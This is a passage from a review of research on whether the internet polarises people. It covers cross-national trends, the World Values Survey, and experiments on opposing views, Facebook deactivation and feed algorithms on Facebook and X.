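Over the whole period, affective polarisation rose in six countries and fell in six. Much of the fall happened before 2000, when few people were online, so this split is weaker evidence against an effect of the internet than people often suggest. After 2000 the trend was upward in ten of the twelve countries, and it was higher than before 2000 in every country except Switzerland. We would expect this pattern if the internet, or anything else that reached all these countries at about the same time, had increased polarisation.

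The figures are too rough to support much more than that. Most countries had only three to seven surveys after 2000. The later rise is statistically clear only in the United States, and the change in trend is clear only there and in Sweden. A common cause would also have to explain why polarisation rose so quickly in the United States but barely changed in Britain and Norway, where people also went online.

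Boxell and colleagues found no link between how fast online news use grew in a country and how fast its polarisation grew. Public polarisation was most closely linked to polarisation among politicians. Politicians may have divided the public, or they may have responded to voters who had already moved apart. The internet could also be an indirect cause if social media encouraged politicians to become more extreme. The comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities because it covers only twelve countries and several trends rose together.

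Issue polarisation shows no clear worldwide rise either. Young and colleagues applied their method to 76 countries surveyed at least twice between 1999 and 2022. The distance between the two opinion groups grew at about a fifth of the American rate, though the survey questions were different. Disagreement within the groups also grew slightly, which makes a division into two camps less clear. The groups were no further apart in countries with more internet users, although Young and colleagues say a study designed to test this is still needed.

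### Sorting without isolation

Most of these studies look for an effect of the internet without testing how it arises. In 2022 Petter Törnberg, one of the researchers behind the Zwarte Piet study, proposed a mechanism that does not require echo chambers. He argued that the internet divides people because it connects them with people outside their own area. When people mostly talk to their neighbours, each place develops its own mix of views, and local supporters of different parties share many of them. When people talk to strangers elsewhere, they are more likely to listen to those who support the same party, so opinions come to follow party lines.

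Suppose two towns each have equal numbers of supporters of parties A and B. Neighbours influence one another until everyone in the first town holds an opinion of 1 on gun laws and everyone in the second holds −1, so both parties average 0. People then start talking to fellow party members in the other town. If A's supporters all settle on 1 and B's on −1, half the population has changed its mind and the parties are 2 points apart, but the overall variance is still 1. The parties moved apart even though every conversation made two people more alike and everyone had contact beyond their own town.

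The parties might instead have settled on the same side, and then everyone would agree. If each party chose its side at random, they would be opposed on about half of all issues. But on those issues the same people would always oppose each other, without the shifting alliances that DiMaggio and colleagues thought would prevent civil strife.

This mechanism could explain why so much contact across party lines coincides with so much sorting, and why views on abortion have become tied to views on other issues. As in Thurner and colleagues' model, connection causes division, but here this can happen without people having more close friends. It is still only a model, and other causes could produce the same alignment. For example, parties may have taken clearer positions on more issues, and their supporters may have followed.

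A dispute between Facebook and Google provides a partial test. Between November 2010 and April 2012, new Facebook users could not find friends by importing their Gmail contacts, while users of other email services still could. Because the popularity of email services varied from place to place, the dispute left some American counties with more Facebook friendships with socially similar counties elsewhere, and others with fewer. *Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) uses these accidental differences to study the long-run effects.

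In counties with more of these like-minded distant ties, people went out to bars and restaurants less. Two randomly chosen residents also became less likely to vote for the same party, as Törnberg's argument predicts. But people in these counties also became less likely to call themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, the opposite of what we would expect if distant ties strengthened party divisions. This counts against part of Törnberg's argument but does not refute it, because the dispute changed where people's Facebook friends lived without noticeably changing how many they had, and the researchers measured similarity between counties instead of between individual friends.

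### Have countries' values converged?

Some of the early hopes were about whole countries and cultures. If easier communication made cultures more alike, countries' average answers to questions about values should have moved closer together. The World Values Survey provides data to check this. Since 1981 it has repeatedly asked people about topics such as divorce, religion and what children should learn, and 76 countries have taken part more than once.

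Countries' average answers grew further apart between 1981 and 2022 on 27 of the 40 questions asked in every survey round. The divergence was largest on questions about personal freedom and tolerance. The standard deviation of national averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

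Countries could diverge while moving in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between about 2000 and 2020, so the gap between them grew by half. Much of the worldwide divergence happened this way, with rich Western countries changing faster than the rest. Disagreement within countries has shown no general trend, rising in some and falling in others.

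These survey results are clear evidence against worldwide convergence, at least on the questions asked, but they are not evidence that the internet drove countries apart. Most of the divergence came in the earlier rounds. Among 33 countries with surveys in each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s, when internet access was spreading quickly. Neighbouring countries became more alike. The distance between two countries is now a better guide to how much their values differ than it was in the 1980s, even though Cairncross had announced the "death of distance" in 1997.

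## Do people move closer when they meet opposing views online?

The early optimists assumed that people who encounter other views move closer to those who hold them, or at least become less hostile to them. Studies of whole societies cannot test this directly because they do not record which opinions each person encountered. Experiments can test it by randomly assigning whose opinions each person sees.

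### One stranger's opinion

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested whether people move away from opinions very different from their own, as the repulsion models assume. In a laboratory at the University of Groningen, 89 sociology students rated 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw a stranger's rating of one issue on a computer, estimated how much they would like this person, and rated the issue again. They did this seven to nine times, with a new stranger and a new issue each time.

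The further apart the two opinions were, the further students moved towards the stranger. According to the fitted curve, a student who differed from the stranger by 20 points moved about 2 points closer, and one who differed by 80 moved about 17. Under the repulsion rule, the second student should have moved away. Students who already agreed with the stranger moved about 4 points away on average, but they could not move closer, so any change counted as moving away.

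Perhaps people are repelled by those they dislike, regardless of how much they disagree. In a second study, 100 students exchanged opinions with live partners. The researchers tried to create dislike beforehand by telling students if their partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a game or had chosen to send them a stigmatising message. After students had seen their partner's opinion, 8.7% of answers moved away from it, compared with 7.4% when the researchers had not tried to create dislike. Chance could easily produce this difference. But the average liking score was only slightly lower, at 56.6 instead of 60.2, and still above the neutral point of 50, so the study shows little about people who dislike each other.

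Older persuasion experiments also suggest that disagreement alone does not repel people, though they differ on the details. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that people in these experiments changed their opinions more as disagreement grew, up to a point, and less beyond it. This looks more like bounded confidence than repulsion.

### A month of opposing tweets

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested longer and more political exposure. In October 2017 they surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side, but the researchers did not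 tell participants this in advance. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts. Before and after the month, everyone responded to ten policy statements, which scored them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points (0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.21 points. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not establish that the two parties react differently, because by a rough calculation the difference between the two effects is of borderline statistical significance.

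Bail and colleagues also give a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered all the weekly questions correctly. This estimate is larger mostly because of how it is calculated, not because people who read more tweets reacted more strongly. The method takes the difference between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not, and attributes all of it to the people who complied. A stricter definition of compliance divides the same difference among fewer people, so the estimated effect on each is larger. The estimate of 0.60 also assumes that people who answered only some of the questions were not affected at all, which is hard to believe.

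The researchers could not identify why Republicans moved. Seeing more political content of any kind, or more posts by women or members of ethnic minorities, might have had the same effect. But in their experiment, a month of seeing opposing views did not bring either party's supporters closer to the other side.

### News from the other side

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a gentler intervention on many more people. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users filled in a survey. At the end, Levy offered a random third the chance to follow up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and another third up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The rest received no offer. About half of those who received an offer accepted it without being paid to.

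People offered the chance to follow outlets from the other side on Facebook saw about 31 extra posts from those outlets over the next two weeks, a small addition to a feed of more than 2,000 posts. They also visited the outlets' websites 79% more often than people who received no offer. People offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts. The largest reason for the difference was that Facebook's feed algorithm showed fewer posts from opposing outlets, even to users who had chosen to follow them.

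About two months later, 17,635 participants took a second survey, and their political opinions had barely moved. The effect was 0.005 standard deviations in the direction of the outlets offered, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the confidence interval excludes a shift larger than 0.8% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy also looked for a backlash, which the average could hide if some people were persuaded and others repelled, and found no sign of one.

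Feelings changed slightly more. People offered opposing outlets ended up 0.03 s.d. less affectively polarised than people offered outlets from their own side, or 0.06 s.d. among those who accepted. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by 0.58 and 0.96 points respectively, though the evidence for this single measure is weaker than for the full index. For comparison, Levy estimates that the American gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 points between 1996 and 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included. The evidence that the two kinds of news had different effects is stronger than the evidence that opposing news improved feelings. People who received no offer were more likely to take the second survey, and once Levy allows for this, the difference between them and people offered opposing outlets is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

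The clearest change was in how hard participants found it to see things from each party's point of view. They had not learned many new facts and did not come to see the other party as less extreme. Levy suggests that they learned the reasons for the other party's positions but did not find those reasons important enough to change their own positions. If so, contact can make people more tolerant, as Cairncross and other optimists hoped, while leaving them just as far apart on the issues.

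Levy also estimates that the thermometer gap would narrow by about 3.9 points if opposing outlets supplied half of the partisan news in people's feeds, and by 0.2 to 0.6 points if the feed were only as mixed as the news people read outside Facebook. These estimates are rough and ignore the possibility that users would leave for another platform.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* presents Levy's result as contradicting the Twitter experiment. The two conflict less than this suggests, because Bail and colleagues' result concerns policy views, while Levy found an improvement in feelings. On policy views, the Twitter experiment found that Republicans moved slightly further from the other side, and Levy found almost no movement.

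### Estimating facts together

When a question has a correct answer, unlike a question of policy opinion, people who exchange answers may move closer together simply because they get closer to the truth. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*. Participants answered politically charged factual questions, saw estimates from other members of their own party, and could revise their answers.

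On Sunstein's argument, both parties should have become more extreme. Instead, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, beliefs became 35% more accurate and the parties less polarised, although Democrats and Republicans never saw each other's answers. Averaging alone cannot explain this, because a group's average stays the same when its members all give one another equal weight. But if well-informed members keep their answers and the others move towards them, each party's average moves closer to the correct answer, and therefore to the other party's average.

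Exchanging estimates does not always help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the benefit depends on how much a few people dominate the network and how the first estimates are distributed. Becker also cautions that the participants wanted to be accurate, and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently.

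In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (2018), Guilbeault, Becker and Centola let liberals and conservatives see each other's answers. They recruited 2,400 people online, showed them a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice, and asked them to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. At first, 74% of liberals but only 61% of conservatives correctly predicted a fall. Participants in mixed networks of 40 then saw the average answer of the four people they were linked to and could revise their own answer twice. The task took five minutes and paid up to $2.50 for accuracy.

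By the end, 88% of conservatives in these networks predicted a fall. Among people who revised their answers alone, the share rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points. In five additional all-conservative networks, the share who got the trend right rose from 59% to 71%, but five networks are too few to distinguish this rise from chance.

Other mixed networks were the same, except that the screen also showed the two parties' logos or the political ideology of each participant's contacts. Guilbeault and colleagues concluded that these cues interfered with learning. In *Can social media networks reduce political polarization* (2018), Centola recommends removing the symbols that "drive people into their political camps". The supplementary results are less clear. Conservatives' average error fell by 0.57 million square kilometres without cues, 0.56 with logos and 0.57 with contacts' ideology shown,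 compared with 0.33 for conservatives who worked alone. Only the improvement without cues differs significantly from working alone, but all three are nearly equal. Liberals improved most when they could see their contacts' ideology. There is better evidence of harm among conservatives who had initially predicted the wrong trend. They corrected themselves detectably more than people working alone only when there were no cues.

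### Talking to an opponent

Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, paid Democrats and Republicans to try a new chat app without telling them that it would pair them with someone from the other party. Each pair discussed immigration or gun control anonymously over a week, and the researchers asked each person for at least 14 replies. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same subject. The researchers analysed 1,419 people, combining their answers to 21 questions into an index of how polarised their policy views and feelings were.

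The table shows how much less polarised people became than the essay writers. The estimates are for participants who completed at least ten exchanges.

| Result | Reduction in polarisation (s.d.) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, full index | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.41 |
| Policy views only | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Feelings only | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.33 |
| Partner's party shown correctly | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
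| Partner shown as a member of own party | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.48 |
| Partner's party not shown | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| Republicans | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Democrats | 0.09 | −0.16 to 0.33 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the conditions. Nothing here suggests that a visible party label stops people from moving closer, although the sea-ice experiment might lead one to expect that it would. A label may matter less once the person behind it has replied a dozen times. Republicans, the group that moved away from opposing views on Twitter, account for most of the effect here, though the difference between the parties could be due to chance.

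The overall result is not very secure either. In *A comment on Combs et al.*, Lacko and Prošek (2025) reproduced the calculations from the original data. But their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured an effect for only two of the results. Combs and colleagues also acknowledge that people willing to download an unknown app and talk to a stranger may not be typical social media users.

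Two other studies suggest that talking to opponents reduces hostility. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* (2024) reports an online experiment in which discussion reduced polarisation less when the two people disagreed. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which a single conversation with a supporter of another party reduced affective polarisation, and the effect was still visible three months later. Participants had feared they would enjoy these conversations less than those with their own side, but they enjoyed them just as much, though they learned slightly less from them.

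If disagreement reduces the benefit, people may benefit partly from discovering that an opponent is more agreeable, or agrees with them more, than they expected. Tone may also matter. Combs and colleagues found that people who became less polarised tended to have had more civil partners. But the researchers did not assign civility at random, and people who are open to persuasion may lead their partners to be more civil.

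Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing tone directly in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. They gave one person in each political conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views, but neither changed their position on policy.

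### When do opposing views backfire?

The Groningen students moved towards people they disagreed with, while the Republicans on Twitter moved away. These results are compatible, because the students saw one number from an anonymous person and the Republicans saw hundreds of messages from recognisable political opponents. Takács and colleagues left out group labels to isolate the effect of disagreement. Their result therefore counts against models in which difference of opinion alone repels people, but not against the possibility that people are repelled by a hostile group.

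Recognising an opponent does not seem to be enough, though. Levy's participants presumably knew where Fox News and MSNBC stood, and many people in the chat experiment knew their partner's party. Levy suggests two other differences. Politicians and commentators may irritate people more than news outlets do, and people paid to keep reading cannot easily avoid what irritates them. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC would probably have declined Levy's offer, but might have followed the Twitter account for the money.

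Bail and colleagues likewise suspect that the choice of speakers mattered, since political elites are more polarised than the public. Combs and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, think people find common ground more easily with an ordinary person. They cite an experiment by Stefano Balietti and colleagues in which people read opposing arguments written by their peers. Participants with conservative views moderated more than those with liberal views.

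The Twitter result could also be partly a fluke, because the effect was small and only 316 Republicans received the offer. Some earlier studies had also reported backfire. They found that correcting a false belief, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, could strengthen it, but Bail and colleagues note that two later studies failed to replicate this.

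Backfire therefore looks like an exception, but the conditions under which people moved closer on policy also seem unusual. Combs and colleagues' participants talked privately, one to one, for up to a week, and had a financial reason to keep going. Exchanges across party lines on the large platforms are usually much shorter and take place in front of an audience, where people may side with their own party to win its approval. In the Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet, most contact between the two camps was hostile.

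## What happens to opinions when a feed is changed or an account is switched off?

The experiments with opposing views added something to what people saw, such as a stranger's rating, a few news outlets or a conversation. Other researchers have paid people to leave a platform or changed how it chooses which posts to show. These experiments test the combined effect of everything people get from a platform, including friends, news, jokes and quarrels, so they come closer to showing how platforms affect opinion.

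### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. By the end, they knew less about the news, and the gap between the parties' policy views had narrowed among them by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

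Two years later, some of the same researchers ran a far larger experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Both groups were therefore paid to leave, and the comparison was between their last five weeks. During that time, 15% to 20% of the six-week group used the platform on a given day, compared with nearly 90% of the others.

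Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations (s.d.), and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030. On its own, the Facebook estimate would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the researchers tested eight outcomes on each platform, and with sixteen independent tests, the chance that at least one reaches that threshold by luck is more than half. They had therefore committed in advance to a stricter standard, which neither estimate met. The effect on the gap in policy views was close to zero on both platforms, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 s.d. in either direction.

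The 2018 reduction in issue polarisation did not recur. Allcott and his co-authors suggest this may be because a presidential campaign surrounds people with politics whether or not they use Facebook, or because the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2018 experiment, which was smaller, may also have overestimated the effect.

The average gap between the parties can stay the same even if both shift in the same direction. Leaving Facebook widened issue polarisation among strong Democrats and narrowed it among strong Republicans, though the change among Republicans was not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that both groups' opinions may have moved towards the Democratic side, which would take Democrats further from the other party and bring Republicans closer to it. People who left Facebook also reported slightly fewer votes for Donald Trump, equivalent to 1.3%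 of his voters switching to Joe Biden. This effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and it is larger than one would expect from the tiny change in how people rated Trump. The evidence for a shift is weak, but a later experiment on X found one in a matching direction.

Experiments elsewhere have mostly found no change in polarisation. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, offered French Facebook users €80 to deactivate their accounts during the 2022 presidential election. Among 2,246 participants, deactivation had no overall effect on political or social polarisation. But midway through, only a little over a third of those meant to have left said they were not checking their feed at all, so the experiment may have mostly tested using Facebook less, rather than quitting it. In Brazil,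 researchers reduced people's exposure to potential sources of misinformation on WhatsApp before the 2022 election. These people recalled fewer false rumours but were no less polarised, according to *Deactivation Experiment*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

### Where Facebook was the more mixed place

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, expected Facebook to worsen relations between ethnic groups in Bosnia and Herzegovina. In July 2019 they had a random half of their participants deactivate it for the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when talk about the war of the 1990s intensifies. They measured how warmly people felt towards other ethnic groups, how willing they were to cooperate with them, and similar attitudes. At the end of the week, those who had left Facebook regarded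 other groups less favourably than those who had stayed, by 0.24 standard deviations.

In towns where most people belonged to the same ethnic group, leaving Facebook clearly lowered people's regard for other groups, but it had no effect in more mixed towns. People who left spent more time with friends and family. In a homogeneous town, this probably meant discussing the war with people from their own group, while those who stayed on Facebook could still come across members of other groups. If this is right, leaving Facebook exposed people to the kind of like-minded discussion that Sunstein feared, but in person.

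But the evidence for this is weak. Only 353 people completed the study, including 60% of those told to leave and 75% of those told to stay. The two groups were similar in the characteristics the researchers recorded, but may have differed in others. The researchers also had not originally planned to compare towns.

Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes to other ethnic groups. Among the 2021 participants only, the effect depended on how ethnically mixed their offline contacts were, as it had in Bosnia.

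A project led by Steve Rathje aims to find out how much such effects vary by country. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut down on social media for two weeks, and to measure how this affects their attitudes towards other groups. The project will also compare countries by income, inequality and democracy. As of the paper's December 2025 version, it had run pilots with 894 people in three countries but not the main experiment.

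### Three changes to the Facebook feed

The researchers working with Meta also changed the feeds of people who kept their accounts. In separate three-month experiments around the 2020 election, they turned off the algorithm, removed reshared posts and reduced content from like-minded sources.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. In another experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. People then saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and learned less about current events. Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded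 sources by about a third, so people saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language.

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on how far apart people's political opinions were. This is hard to reconcile with the view that echo chambers or algorithms are quickly driving people apart, because the changes to the feeds were large and ideological segregation on Facebook is high.

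In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected to the chronological-feed study in a letter to *Science*, the journal that had published it. Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit the spread of misinformation, so for part of the experiment the people who kept the algorithm saw less misinformation than usual. If Facebook's everyday algorithm spreads more misinformation than this version did, the experiment understated the difference between the algorithm and a chronological feed.

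Guess and colleagues stood by their results, and had already cautioned in their paper that an experiment at another time might turn out differently. Because they assigned the feeds at random, the comparison is still fair for the algorithm Facebook used in those months. The objection is that it may not hold for the algorithm Facebook uses the rest of the time. This objection mainly concerns misinformation, and nobody has shown that the everyday algorithm would have changed the results on polarisation.

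The independence of the research is also open to question. According to Allcott and his co-authors, the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication. But Meta paid for the work and employed some of the authors, and only Meta could change the feeds. Later researchers found ways to run such experiments without a platform's permission.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

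Replacing an algorithm changes many things at once. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking of only one kind of content. They had users of X install a browser extension that identified posts expressing hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. The researchers explain in an article on State of Digital Publishing that the extension did not remove any posts, so users who scrolled far enough could still find them.

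The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and included 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer towards the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, according to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. Those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. The effects were about the same for supporters of both parties.

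The researchers compare the effect of their ten-day experiment to about three years of change in affective polarisation. This fits the long-run decline in Americans' ratings of the other party, which is about 2 points every three years. Unlike that trend, though, the experiment's effect may not last. The effect is larger than the one in Levy's Facebook experiment, where adding news from the other side narrowed the gap in feelings by less than a point. How hostile people's feeds are may therefore matter more than which side the posts come from.

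*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested changes over a much longer period, six months during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension applied one of five alternative ranking algorithms to people's feeds on three platforms. The study had 9,386 participants, all of whom used social media on desktop computers. Affective polarisation fell compared with a control group whose feeds stayed the same. A feed change designed to reduce hostility can therefore do so, even though turning off the algorithm did not.

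### Turning X's algorithm on

The people in the chronological-feed experiment had all used Meta's algorithms before the researchers turned them off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of turning an algorithm on. In 2023 X users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Because anyone could switch, the researchers did not need X's help to run the experiment.

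The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey. For the 1,206 of them who had started with the chronological feed, the experiment compares turning the algorithm on with leaving it off. For the other 3,759, it compares turning the algorithm off with leaving it on.

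The table shows some of the results as percentages. The figures for followed accounts come from the 2,387 participants whose lists of accounts the researchers could collect.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
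| Unfavourable view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). The intervals are wide, so each effect could be much smaller or larger than estimated, but the direction is consistent.

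Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The index moved by 0.02 s.d., still in the conservative direction, which could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.06, so turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back by as much as turning it on had shifted them.

Neither change affected how people felt about the two parties or which one they supported. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

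### Why turning it off changed nothing

In the table, the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout answered differently from the other three groups, whose answers are similar. Everyone in those three groups had used the algorithm, either before the experiment or during it. After seven weeks, people who had started using it for the experiment answered much like people who had used it all along. We would expect this pattern if using the algorithm changes opinions and the change lasts after people stop using it.

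Gauthier and his co-authors think the effect lasts because people start to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them. Suppose Eve uses the chronological feed and follows only friends and newspapers. She turns on the algorithm, which shows her a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes the post and follows the activist. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see the activist's posts because she now follows that account.

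The researchers tested parts of this explanation by collecting the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. People who turned on the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never turned it on. If they had gone back to the chronological feed then, they would have kept seeing these posts.

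But the researchers did not have anyone turn the algorithm on and then off again, so they did not directly observe whether the new opinions last. The 60% figure also comes from a small part of the sample, because only 599 people in total let the researchers record their feeds at the end. And people may have followed new accounts as a by-product of seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, which could have changed their opinions even if they had followed no one new.

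The people in the two starting groups also differed. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X to follow the news. When the researchers reweighted the data to match the groups on such characteristics, turning the algorithm on still had a different effect from turning it off. They acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might explain both why people choose a chronological feed and why they react more strongly to an algorithmic one.

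The shift to the right could have happened without anyone at X intending it. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,000 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm favours posts that attract attention. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the political effect may be a by-product of favouring such posts (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). In 2023 the posts that attracted the most attention on X were often conservative, but elsewhere they might lean the other way. Earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

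### What this means for the Facebook results

The result from X offers a new explanation for why Facebook's chronological feed had no effect. If an algorithm changes whom people follow, turning it off after years of use will not show what effect it had. The null result still shows that switching to a chronological feed would not quickly depolarise Facebook's users, but not that the algorithm never affected their opinions.

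The argument doesn't extend easily to the other two Facebook experiments. Removing reshared posts and reducing like-minded content changed what people saw even from accounts they already followed. If opinions depended on a continuing supply of such content, these changes should have had some effect. Opinions might already have settled after years on Facebook, but that is a different explanation, and the account lists from X do not support it.

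Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that their mechanism explains why leaving a platform can have political effects even though switching to a chronological feed does not, since people who leave no longer see the accounts they follow. The 2018 experiment fits this explanation, but the 2020 experiment fits it less well because leaving Facebook barely changed polarisation and the effect on votes for Trump did not meet the researchers' threshold.

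Facebook and X may also differ. Users of X see a lot of politics, and its algorithm favoured one side in 2023. If Facebook's algorithm did not favour a side in 2020, turning it on might not have moved the average opinion. Nobody has run an experiment that turns the algorithm on at Facebook, where almost everyone has already used it.

The studies agree more than the headlines suggest. Neither found that turning off an algorithm changed opinions, and neither found an effect on affective polarisation. The experiment on X also found that turning an algorithm on can shift opinions.

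### Did opinions shift without polarising?

The result from X appears to show average opinion changing without polarisation. The average moved to the right, while the gap in feelings between the parties stayed the same. A researcher who had measured only affective polarisation would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

It is less clear whether policy opinions also moved further apart. The algorithm showed more conservative content to both sides, but the shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. If only people on the right move further right, the gap between the two sides grows.

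Democrats made up 46% of the sample. If they did not move, and made up the same share of the people who turned the algorithm on, the others must have moved by about 0.22 s.d. to produce an average shift of 0.12 s.d., and the gap between the two groups would have grown by the same 0.22 s.d. This is only an illustration, because the researchers caution that their sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. But the experiment does not rule out issue polarisation, even though it found no affective polarisation.

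Leaving Facebook in 2020 may have shifted opinions, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans seem to have moved in the same direction, which would leave the distance between them roughly the same.

### Longer periods and whole societies

Most of these experiments lasted a few weeks, and the longest lasted six months. The 2020 estimate suggests that five weeks on Facebook raise affective polarisation by 0.031 s.d. If every further five weeks added as much, a year would add about 0.32 s.d. But Boxell and his colleagues estimate that American affective polarisation has grown by only 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978. An effect of this size therefore cannot keep accumulating at the same rate, and most of it would have to level off or fade.

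By the same arithmetic, an effect of just 0.002 s.d. every five weeks would add up to the whole average yearly rise. None of these experiments could detect an effect that small, so a null result rules out little. Allcott and his co-authors therefore conclude that if Facebook contributes to polarisation, the effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up.

The people who take part are also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 experiment, and only 52,821 (0.5%) agreed to take part and were willing to leave for the money on offer. The researchers weighted their results to match Facebook's users in traits such as race, party and education, but people who would not leave for $150 may react differently to leaving.

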